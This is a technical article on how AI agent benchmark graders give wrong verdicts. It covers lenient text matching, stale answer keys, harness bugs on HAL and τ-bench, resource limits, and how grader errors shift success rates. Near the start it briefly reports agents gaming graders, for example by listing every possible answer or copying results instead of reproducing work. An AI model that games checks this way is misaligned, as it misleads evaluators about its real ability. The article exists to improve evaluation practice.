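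Text matching can wrongly pass agents as well as wrongly fail them. If a grader only checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in a message, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, or by denying the correct one ("the answer is not 54.04"). Zhu and colleagues found that faults in WebArena's text matching inflated scores by 5.2%. The same benchmark wrongly failed five of the 23 runs in Dong and colleagues' audit, so making its matching looser or stricter would reduce one type of error but increase the other.

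Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent could also pass 20 of the 45 tasks in the original CORE-Bench set without reproducing the paper, for example by copying a number from results already in the files. Kapoor's team had raised the score after examining failures. The later review also examined passes and showed that some of those were questionable too. However, the shortcuts don't seem to explain the high scores, because the best agent still got 100% on the corrected version.

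### How to find wrong verdicts

A team can test a grader before any agent uses it by giving it runs whose correct verdict is already known. In the airline example, the customer wants to move a return flight to 27 May. An engineer could write a few short scripts that act as the agent:

| What the scripted agent does | Correct verdict | A wrong verdict suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the reference solution | Pass | A broken task or answer key |
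| Makes the same change after extra searches | Pass | A grader that is too strict about the route |
| Does nothing | Fail | A task that needs no work |
| Announces the change without making it | Fail | A grader that trusts the agent's messages |
| Moves the flight to 28 May | Fail | A check that ignores the date |
| Makes the change and cancels another booking | Fail | A check that covers too little of the database |

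These scripts cost almost nothing to run, and the team can rerun them whenever it edits the grader. If the correct response is a refusal, an agent that does nothing will leave the database in the right state, so the task needs another check, such as whether the agent told the customer that the ticket can't be changed.

Running the reference solution through the grader would have exposed OSWorld's missing battery but not the Pylint problem, because the human fix contains the function that the tests import. To find tests that are too narrow, a team needs at least one correct solution written independently of the reference. Engineers can write one, or the team can look for one among runs by strong agents that the grader marked as failures.

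An empty solution is also too easy a test for some graders. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests always reject an empty patch, and its false acceptances come from patches that are almost right. Wrong solutions are therefore most useful for testing a grader when they resemble mistakes an agent might make, like the deliberately faulty patches in *SWE-ABS*.

Once agents have attempted the tasks, their results can help identify which verdicts to check. Anthropic advises distrusting any task that a leading model never passes. This fits OpenAI's audit, in which more than half of the problems that o3 struggled with were faulty. Passes can be suspect too. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent may have found a shortcut if it fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. On a contaminated benchmark, a pass on a supposedly impossible task is also worth checking.

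However, a team that rereads only failed runs can only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search both failed and passing runs. The model checked whether the agent's answer in each failed run was reasonable, and whether the agent in each passing run had really run the paper's code and done the right calculation. People then read all the failed runs and every run the model had flagged. The researchers still expect to find more faults, because some appear only when a particular agent triggers them.

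After correcting a grader, the team should re-grade the saved runs of every agent it wants to compare. Otherwise the agent whose failures somebody read most carefully will have an advantage.

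## What happens when the answer key goes out of date?

An answer key can become wrong even if no one changes the harness. From then on, the grader fails agents that give the current answer and passes agents that give the old one. A few outdated keys can therefore make a worse agent score higher than a better one.

### Three ways a key goes stale

A correct answer can become wrong when the fact changes. The question set SelfAware, released in 2023, lists China as the world's most populated country, but the answer is now India. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, tested a web agent on tasks on live sites and found that 13 of 100 published answers were out of date or used a different definition of the figure.

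In other cases the website or software changes, and the agent can no longer do the task. One task in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, depended on speedtest.net's feature for exporting results, which the site later removed. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), other sites moved their pages or began to block automated visitors. Blocked or dead sites also account for the broken AssistantBench tasks that Dong and colleagues found. Booking tasks expire on a known date. More than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024.

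A key also goes out of date when the rule behind the task changes. Suppose the airline in the earlier examples starts to allow changes to basic economy flights for a fee. An engineer updates the policy document that the agent reads but forgets the answer keys, which still require a refusal and an unchanged database. An agent that follows the new policy now fails, and one that refuses every request passes. If the engineer had forgotten both, the keys would match the policy the agent reads, but the suite would be testing a rule that the airline no longer has.

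### How stale keys can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is out of date for 100 of them. Agent A looks things up and gives the current answer 90% of the time. Agent B relies on what it learned in training and gives the old answer 85% of the time. For the other 900 questions, the old and current answers are the same.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
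| Correct answers, 900 current keys | 810 | 765 |
| Correct answers, 100 stale keys | 90 | 0 |
| Answers that match a stale key | 0 | 85 |
| **Measured score** | 81% | 85% |
| **True score** | 90% | 76.5% |

Agent A is 13.5 points better than Agent B, but the harness scores it four points lower. The stale keys cause 90 false rejections for A and 85 false acceptances for B.

If A gives the current answer at rate $a$, B gives the old one at rate $b$, and a share $s$ of the keys is stale, the harness compares $a(1-s)$ with $b$. A falls behind when

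$$s > 1-\frac{b}{a}$$

which here is 5.6%. The example assumes that A never gives an old answer and B never gives a new one. Most real agents do some of each, so it would usually take more stale keys to reverse their order.

A task that has become impossible distorts a ranking less if every agent fails it. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, every score falls by a tenth and the order stays the same. But an agent may still guess the stored answer. An early version of Han's agent, for example, answered from memory when it ran into a CAPTCHA. A grader that only compares answers would pass such a run whenever the remembered answer matched the key, and would fail an agent that reported the blocked page.

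### How outdated are popular question sets?

The best measurements come from question answering, not from agents. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular sets of factual questions in July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. They then found the current answers with an automated search and compared them with the answer keys.

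| Question set | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated share of time-sensitive keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2% | 37% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 14% | 64% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 20% | 37% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11% | 28% |

The last column covers only the time-sensitive questions. Outdated keys affect about 0.8% of all TriviaQA questions and 7% of all TruthfulQA questions. Even these figures may be too high, because people who checked 105 of the search results found about 10% of them wrong.

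The paper's figure of 64% outdated answers for BoolQ conflicts with its other results. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched both the key and the current fact on 61% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. The key must have been up to date for those, so at most 39% can be outdated. The reported shares for BoolQ and Natural Questions are also identical, to two decimal places, to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same two sets, which could be a copying error.

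Jiang and colleagues then tested eight language models. GPT-4o-mini lost the most from outdated keys. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the question set, it gave the current answer but was marked wrong. It also got credit for some outdated answers, which offset part of the loss. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, it scored 36% against the key and 51% against current facts. That 15-point gap would change its score on all of TruthfulQA by about three points. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives a change of less than 0.2 points.

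On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, an outdated answer key reversed the order of two models. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 70% to 59% according to the key, but lost by 58% to 64% when Jiang and colleagues used current facts. These questions make up only 14% of BoolQ, so the reversal would shift the gap on the full set by about 2.4 points, which would change the order only if the models were already close.

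The models in this study answered without tools. An agent that can search the web should give the current answer more often, so stale keys may lower its score more, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. They found that what a model reads affects which answer it gives. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text, some of it now out of date. GPT-4o-mini matched current facts four points more often than it matched the keys when it answered without the passage, but 15 points less often when it was given the passage.

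### When the answers age instead of the key

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed criteria for success instead of stored answers. Its 77 everyday tasks include choosing a backpack within a budget and finding studios to rent. A judge model compares the agent's claims with the live version of the pages the agent cites, then scores the work.

Huang and colleagues graded the same saved runs of all 77 tasks three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agent's work was the same each time, but prices, review counts and available dates had changed. Random variation in the judge is unlikely to explain the drop, because its scores stayed between 85.5% and 86.3% when it graded another set of runs five times with the web evidence held fixed.

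The grader in this benchmark uses current data, so a saved recommendation that was correct when the agent made it loses points if the price has since gone up. A team that graded last month's saved runs alongside today's would therefore put the older agent at a disadvantage of about 7.6 points.

In a separate test, three agents attempted the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and the judge graded each round immediately. The agents' order by average score was the same both times, and 87% of the comparisons between agents on individual tasks also came out the same way. This supports comparing agents that run and are graded at the same time. It doesn't show that a ranking of saved runs would stay the same if they were graded a month later, because an agent that cites many prices could lose more points than one that cites encyclopedias.

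### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Put a date in the question | A test of whether the agent can find current information |
| Freeze a copy of the site | The changes and faults of real websites |
| Compute the key at grading time | A fixed key that other teams can reproduce |
| Have a judge check the live source | Repeatable scores, and some accuracy |
| Give tasks an expiry date | Tasks, and comparison with the full set |
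| Publish a repaired edition | Comparison with older scores |

Including a date in a question can keep its answer from changing. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) removed a question about the current 100-metre world record and added one about the earnings target in Adobe's press release for the last quarter of 2023. That target won't change, but future models may learn it in training and answer without visiting the site.

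Bookings need future dates, so Akkil and colleagues have the harness fill them in when the task runs. A hotel search, for instance, always uses a start date 20 days ahead. Other teams had moved expired dates forward in different ways, often without explaining how. The choice of date can affect a task's difficulty, because the agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a later one. The available hotels still vary from day to day, so Akkil and colleagues had people grade the results. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on their version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for the original. Outdated tasks can't explain the whole difference, because the new version also replaced easy questions and required the agent to stay on the named website.

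Frozen copies keep the key and the site consistent. *WebArena-Pro*, for example, has 300 tasks on 20 web applications that each team hosts itself. *ChurnBench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, freezes its data during each run, which makes runs exactly reproducible but somewhat less realistic. The loss of realism can be large. When *WAREX* added network faults and unexpected pop-ups to three web benchmarks, including WebArena, success rates dropped significantly.

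Even a frozen copy can become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks in a repaired edition of WebArena because its authors couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia those tasks need.

Computing the key at grading time works when a reliable source records the current answer, such as an airline's database for today's fare. Web pages are less dependable, and XLANG Lab found that site redesigns had broken some of OSWorld's grading scripts. Automatic lookups also make mistakes. The search that Jiang and colleagues used was wrong 10% of the time, so replacing every key with its results would reduce the number of errors only if more than 10% of the old keys were wrong.

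Several benchmarks therefore still rely on people to check their answer keys. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), annotators recheck the answers in the FreshQA question set every week. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), the researchers commit to checking 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals because their answer keys come from websites. They plan to automate the checks only after an automatic version has proved accurate.

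A judge that checks the live source can accept many different correct answers, but it also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors in agents' claims and citations, and their judge caught 91% of them. It did worst on altered values such as prices, catching 86%, and outdated information tends to produce this kind of error. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the unaltered claims. Checking a cited page can't reveal that the page is out of date, or that a better offer was available elsewhere.

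Storing time-stamped evidence with each answer, as Han recommends, avoids some of these problems. A judge can then use the saved page to decide whether the answer was right when the agent gave it, and the live page to decide whether it is still right. This would let a team re-grade month-old runs fairly, though it would need more storage. The saved pages still wouldn't show a cheaper flight on a site that the agent never opened.

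If a task has an expiry date, the harness stops scoring it after that date until someone has checked it again. OSWorld-Verified takes a milder approach and labels tasks whose environment is likely to change. Removing tasks can greatly affect the score. When *Back to Basics* (2026) left out 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were outdated or no agent could complete them from the authors' network, one agent's success rate rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. The judge had passed 17 of that agent's attempts at the removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong. Expiry dates also tend to remove the fastest-changing tasks first, and those are the best test of whether an agent looks things up.

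### Repaired editions

OSWorld-Verified shows how much work a repair can take. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported problems. Where possible, they changed the grading script rather than the task, to keep new scores closer to old ones.

Some of the repairs will also go out of date. For certain booking tasks, the team extended the booking period from four months to eight or more, which only postpones the expiry. Cui and colleagues also found false rejections in OSWorld-Verified, so the repairs did not remove every grading fault.

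WebArena's sites are frozen copies, so its repair mostly addressed faults that had been there from the start. *WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 tasks that clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons. The changes reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one agent tested. In one example from ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes, a task asked for the "full address" of every international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents had interpreted "full address" in different ways, so the new version asks for each airport's name, state and postcode.

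Another team still found problems in the revised tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) classed 42 of 623 tasks, or 7%, as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. The team dropped those tasks and built its own common grading harness, partly because some of the official graders didn't work with its agent. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with other WebArena Verified scores.

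An edition's name may not identify its tasks either. "WebArena Verified Hard" has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in ServiceNow's project documentation, *WebArena-Verified*. However, the software records enough to tell versions apart. Each task has a revision number that goes up when its definition changes, and each result includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone edits the grading code or the task data.

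The harness also saves the agent's answer and a log of its network traffic, so a team can re-grade old runs under a corrected key without running the agent again. Runs from the original WebArena would usually lack these records, so a fair comparison would require new runs.

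## How can a harness record a wrong score without raising an error?

A harness can record a wrong score without raising an error because a missing or faulty verdict usually looks like an ordinary one. If the grader never runs, for instance, the harness typically stores a zero, the same score as a failed trial. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found several such faults on two public leaderboards. Liu recalculated their numbers from published files, without running an agent or calling a model.

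The two leaderboards are HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the leaderboard of τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a shared harness for HAL, partly to eliminate common bugs, and ran 21,730 trials on nine benchmarks (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They published all the logs, which made the audit possible. Both teams maintain their leaderboards carefully, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the faults.

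### The agent that often went ungraded

HAL runs τ-bench's airline tasks with two agent harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while the Generalist is a general-purpose agent. Liu looked at the 41 tasks (out of 50) whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models HAL had tested with both harnesses, the Generalist's success rate was 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's, and it was lower for eight of the nine. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

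Most of that gap came from the way the Generalist ends a conversation:

1. τ-bench runs its grader only when a trial formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The Generalist has its own control loop. When it has finished, it sends the customer one closing message and exits.
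3. The simulated customer isn't expecting this message and usually doesn't answer it with the stop signal.
4. The trial therefore never formally ends, the grader never checks the database, and the harness stores a reward of 0.

In the earlier example, a Generalist agent could move the customer's return flight to 27 May, confirm the change, exit and still score zero because the grader didn't run. The grader would have run if the agent had transferred the customer to a human before exiting. It ran in 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's trials and 51% of the Generalist agent's.

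Liu graded the remaining trials by replaying the agent's tool calls in a copy of the environment and applying τ-bench's reward rule. The Generalist's success rate on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the 13-point gap between them became a tie.

The tie is an average over models. With o4-mini, the Generalist rose from 18% to 38%, close to Tool-Calling's 41%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it ended up 11 points ahead, and with o3 it was still 11 points behind. Each comparison uses only 40 to 82 Generalist trials, so the overall shift is better established than the result for any one model.

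Most of the gain also came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The agent that returned only empty responses showed that τ-bench is lenient on these tasks, so some of the newly passing trials may not have helped the customer much. The comparison is still fair because Tool-Calling had benefited from the same leniency. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%. Among these tasks, Liu found 23 ungraded trials that received a zero even though the agent had made the required change.

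Leaving out the ungraded trials would not have fixed the score. About 59% of the Generalist's graded trials passed (30% divided by 51%), well above the 43% for all trials. The graded trials were not a random sample, because the agent's own behaviour determined whether the grader ran.

It is sensible to grade a conversation once it is over, and for an agent to stop when it has finished. The fault appeared only when HAL combined a benchmark that waits for a signal with an agent that doesn't trigger one.

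### Failed calls that count against the agent

Missing verdicts and answers can distort scores in other harnesses too. *MANGO Arena*, a test of agents that manage a simulated supply chain, treated a failed call to a model as "no valid order". The agent's company then ordered nothing for that period, and the harness logged a rule violation. In the first round this affected 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and eight calls to another model. *MANGO Arena* (2026) recommends counting an agent's decisions separately from the cases in which it made none.

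A separate count is useful because the causes can differ. One model had hit a limit on requests per minute, which had nothing to do with its ability. In a later round, DeepSeek failed seven times because it used its full allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A team that knew about those failures could reasonably count them against the model.

Some teams count such failures as zeros on purpose. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) gives a trial no credit if the test environment crashes or a model call times out, to keep its scores comparable with the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard. This is defensible if readers can see how many trials were affected, but harnesses rarely report the number. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and found that none reported failed, errored or skipped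 trials beside the main score. Most dropped the failures with no visible count. In the same paper, re-scoring saved outputs under different reporting rules changed some scores by as much as 20.9 points.

### Costs counted twice

HAL also reports what each agent cost to run, and Liu found that many of these figures were double the real amount. The harness sends each model call through a wrapper library, which passes it to the model provider's own software. The logging tool records both layers, so one call produces two nested entries with the same response and token count, and HAL added both to the total.

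Adding up every entry avoids missing a call, but the total is correct only when each call produces one entry. Some calls produced two, depending on the agent harness and the model's provider. Of 134 complete evaluation runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct number of tokens and 46 had the correct number. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost.

If every cost had doubled, the agents would have stayed in the same order. Because only some did, an agent that cost $40 could appear at $80 and look more expensive than one that cost $60. This matters on HAL because its charts plot accuracy against cost to show which agents are worth their price.

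HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* listed a Claude Opus 4.1 agent at $149.98 for 50 tasks, and Liu calculated $74.99. Both prices are believable, so the listed price didn't reveal the error. HAL's researchers had removed duplicate entries when they prepared transcripts for their own analysis, but the code that calculated the cost column didn't remove them.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

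Another fault in HAL affected the saved records. τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it carries out. To find the correct end state, the grader resets the database and replays the reference actions through the same environment, which adds them to the list. HAL then saved the whole list, including the reference actions, as the agent's actions.

Replaying the reference actions in the real environment faithfully produces the correct end state, but it left the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

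These records can mislead anyone who reuses them. A judge model that reads the action list could pass an agent that announced a flight change without making it, because the list includes the call that makes the change. A loop detector could flag a successful agent for doing everything twice. A team that trains a model on the records would be training it partly on the answer key.

Deleting the end of each list doesn't remove all of the grader's actions. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran immediately and the harness then added the agent's closing message, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded Generalist trials because it counted a trial as graded only if the record ended with the reference actions. Liu later published a correction.

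The corrected method compares the stored list of actions with the tool calls in the model's raw output and attributes any unmatched action to the grader. Liu tested it on records whose reference solution has at least two steps. Replaying the unmodified lists reproduced the recorded reward 70% of the time, and removing the grader's actions before replaying raised this to 92%.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, criteria and decision. Given Liu's finding, each entry also has to identify who produced it. Otherwise, a more complete log makes it easier to confuse the grader with the agent.

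### Re-grading is a new measurement

Re-grading saved runs is the usual remedy for a faulty grader or an outdated answer key, but it can introduce new errors. Liu re-graded public τ²-bench files with four versions of the benchmark's software and found three kinds of change.

| Re-grade | What users were told | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking, release 1.0.1 | Old and new scores aren't comparable | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
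| Airline, release 1.0.0 | A list of task fixes, with no warning about comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom, release 1.0.1 | Nothing about the fault | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a real correction. In the runs Liu compared, no pass became a failure, and the grading code caused every change in score. The correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions. The developers published scores from before and after, so readers could see what had changed.

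The airline release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. A reader who compared a re-graded file with one that still had its original scores would be comparing results from two different tests, and couldn't tell from the scores.

The telecom scores fell because the re-grading command failed to detect that some runs used τ²-bench's solo mode, in which the agent operates the customer's phone itself and there is no simulated customer. The command checked for one specific agent name, but four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message, so the phone never reached its correct final state.

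The command kept running after failed calls because release 1.0.1 had made replays lenient, so that old files would still work after a tool changed. It printed a warning for each failed call and still produced a score. One file's score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Someone who saw only the 0.17 would have had no reason to doubt it, since many agents do badly on hard tasks. Liu also re-graded a file from the solo agent that the command does recognise, and it got its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop.

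### Notes beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own files. HAL had also added notes to the leaderboard, which say that:

- some costs count the same response twice, and the error differs between rows
- the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's
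- users should remove the reference actions from the airline records before treating the rest as the agent's

As of 3 November, the scores, costs and records were unchanged. HAL's team had archived its code repository in July and had not yet recalculated the costs. The τ-bench and τ²-bench developers had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault had not yet been approved.

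Confirming three faults in five weeks is fast, and the notes are clear. But the notes are on web pages, so they don't reach anyone who downloaded the records earlier or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, so that anyone who downloads the files also gets the list.

Nobody knows how common such faults are. Liu expects many more, because other benchmarks also grade only after a conversation ends, and other harnesses also log calls in layers. The audit found its cases in a few days, but it covered only two leaderboards, both of which published enough for an outsider to check.

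### The computing environment

The machine that runs a trial can also change the score. If memory or processor time runs short, or the network fails, an agent that writes and tests software can appear less skilled than it is.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any trial that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, whereas the official leaderboard's provider allows brief overruns.

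The engineers then ran the same model and agent harness under six resource limits. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of trials to fail with strict limits, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict limits.

Infrastructure errors don't explain all of that difference. Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources changed the success rate by no more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages. If the memory limit is tight, the trial runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other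 models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

The two limits test different things, and neither is wrong. Anthropic recommends setting two values for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher one at which the system stops the trial, chosen so that scores at both are about the same. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

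Time limits can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent harnesses on a corrected version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. Codex's advantage was mostly speed, which is valuable to a user but isn't the same as being able to solve more tasks.

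More than half of the failed trials in the tests had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, although the two ran different models. These figures exclude trials that ended in other infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original total. A harness that recorded all those excluded trials as zeros would greatly understate what the agents can do.

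A faulty environment can raise scores as well. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, and it passed outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37%. The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight other tasks whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

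### Checks on the harness

Liu proposes several checks that each take only a few lines of code and don't change the tasks or the rules for passing them.

| Check | What it would have exposed |
| --- | --- |
| Report the share of trials that the grader scored | 51% for the Generalist, against 98% for Tool-Calling |
| Add up costs from top-level calls only, and publish the ratio of the two totals | A ratio of 2 in some rows and 1 in others |
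| Label each logged action with its author | Reference actions in the agent's list |
| Give the version of the grader and tasks with every score | Airline scores based on different criteria |
| After a re-grade, publish what changed for each task | The reversals in banking and airline, and the collapse in telecom |
| Stop a re-grade if too many replayed calls give a different result | The missing phone tools in telecom |

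Readers can also use the graded share to work out how wrong a score could be, as they can with the number of runs stopped by a loop detector. The Generalist's reported success rate was 30%, and 49% of its trials were ungraded, so the rate could be anything from 30% to 79%. That range is too wide to support any conclusion about general-purpose agents. By contrast, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports scoring 2,062 of 2,073 planned trials (99.47%) in one set of experiments. The missing 11 could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point.

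Labelling each action with its source works best if the harness does it from the start. To clean HAL's existing records, Liu had to work out which actions came from the grader. A simpler safeguard is to have the grader replay its reference actions in a separate environment, where they can't get into the agent's record.

Version numbers identify scores that aren't comparable. τ²-bench now keeps results from its 1.x and 2.0 releases on separate leaderboard tabs. To put an older agent on the new leaderboard, a team still has to re-grade its saved runs or run it again. Re-grading is cheaper, but the team should look closely at any score that changes a lot before publishing it.

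These checks would probably have missed the broken Terminal-Bench build. The grader returned a verdict on every trial, so the share of trials graded would have looked normal, and nobody had re-graded anything. Testing the grader with known wrong answers would catch that kind of fault, but only if the team repeats the test whenever it rebuilds the environment, even if the grading code hasn't changed.

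## How far do grader errors move a measured success rate?

Grader errors can nearly double a weak agent's measured success rate. They can also make a strong agent look much less consistent than it is, while lowering its average score by only a few points. The size of the distortion depends on the agent's true success rate and the grader's two error rates. For measures of consistency, it also depends on whether the errors occur at random or always on the same tasks.

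### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of successes that the grader accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it accepts. Accepted successes then make up $p \times \text{TPR}$ of all trials, and accepted failures make up $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. Together they give the measured rate, $q$:

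$$q = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR **Youden's J**. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes failures at the same rate as successes.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of successes and 22% of failures, so that J is 0.73.

| True rate | Added by false acceptances | Lost to false rejections | Measured rate |
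| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 17.6 points | 1.0 points | 36.6% |
| 50% | 11.0 points | 2.5 points | 58.5% |
| 80% | 4.4 points | 4.0 points | 80.4% |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 4.5 points | 87.7% |
| 100% | 0 points | 5.0 points | 95.0% |

A weak agent produces many failures that the grader can wrongly accept, so a true success rate of 20% is measured as about 37%. False rejections matter more for a strong agent, because it has few failures. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), where FPR is the share of failures the grader accepts and TPR is the share of successes it accepts. For this grader, that rate is 81%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a crossover of 75% for a grader that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures.

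Grader errors also shrink the measured difference between agents. By the formula, if the grader makes errors at the same rates on two agents, a real gap of 10 points between them appears as 7.3 points. Around a 50% success rate, detecting the smaller gap takes nearly twice as many trials.

### Random errors and task-fixed errors

Some grader errors are random, as when a judge model misgrades one transcript in 20. Others recur in every trial of a task, as when a wrong answer key fails every correct trial. Both kinds can lower the average success rate by the same amount, but they have very different effects on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ trials.

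Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of trials on every task, and the grader never accepts a failure but rejects 5% of successes. If the errors are random, each success has a 5% chance of rejection. If they are task-fixed, the grader rejects every success on 5% of the tasks and none on the others.

| | One trial | All eight trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 95% | 66% |
| Measured, task-fixed errors | 90.25% | 63% |
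| Measured, random errors | 90.25% | 44% |

A task-fixed error ruins a task once, however many trials the agent makes. A random error gets a new chance in every trial, and one wrong rejection in eight is enough to spoil the whole set. If $f$ is the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{measured pass}^k = \begin{cases}(1-f)\times\text{true pass}^k & \text{task-fixed errors}\\ (1-f)^k\times\text{true pass}^k & \text{random errors}\end{cases}$$

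The formula for random errors holds even if some tasks are harder than others, but the one for task-fixed errors holds only if the faulty tasks are of typical difficulty. With random errors, even an agent that never fails would get a pass^8 of only 66%. Unlike pass^8, pass@k is lowered less by random errors than by task-fixed ones, because it needs just one success. Further trials can make up for a random rejection, but not for a task that the grader always fails.

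False acceptances can also be tied to particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its trials on every task, but the grader accepts every trial on 10% of the tasks. The measured success rate is 55%. The agent's true pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, but the harness reports 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁸, or about 10%. If the grader instead accepted a random 10% of failed trials, the measured success rate would also be 55%, but the measured pass^8 would be only 0.8%. When false acceptances are tied to tasks, measured pass^k can't fall below the share of tasks that always pass, so a weak agent appears to do some tasks reliably.

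The τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing have this effect. To guard against such tasks, *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated graders, uses τ²-bench's verdicts only for tasks that pass a set of checks. Its test cases include an empty run and a run without its last change to the database. A sound grader should distinguish both from the full run.

### Which errors do real graders make?

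Scripted graders mostly make task-fixed errors because they apply the same rule every time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer cancels two flights and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds 402 and 306 dollars to get 708. The answer key requires the string "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer wanted to cancel. If an agent does this task correctly in eight runs, the grader will mark all eight as failures.

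A rigid script can still give mixed verdicts on the same task. If a test requires a particular function name that isn't given in the task, an agent may choose that name in some trials and a different one in others. The harness then records the agent's work as inconsistent, even though it is equally good each time.

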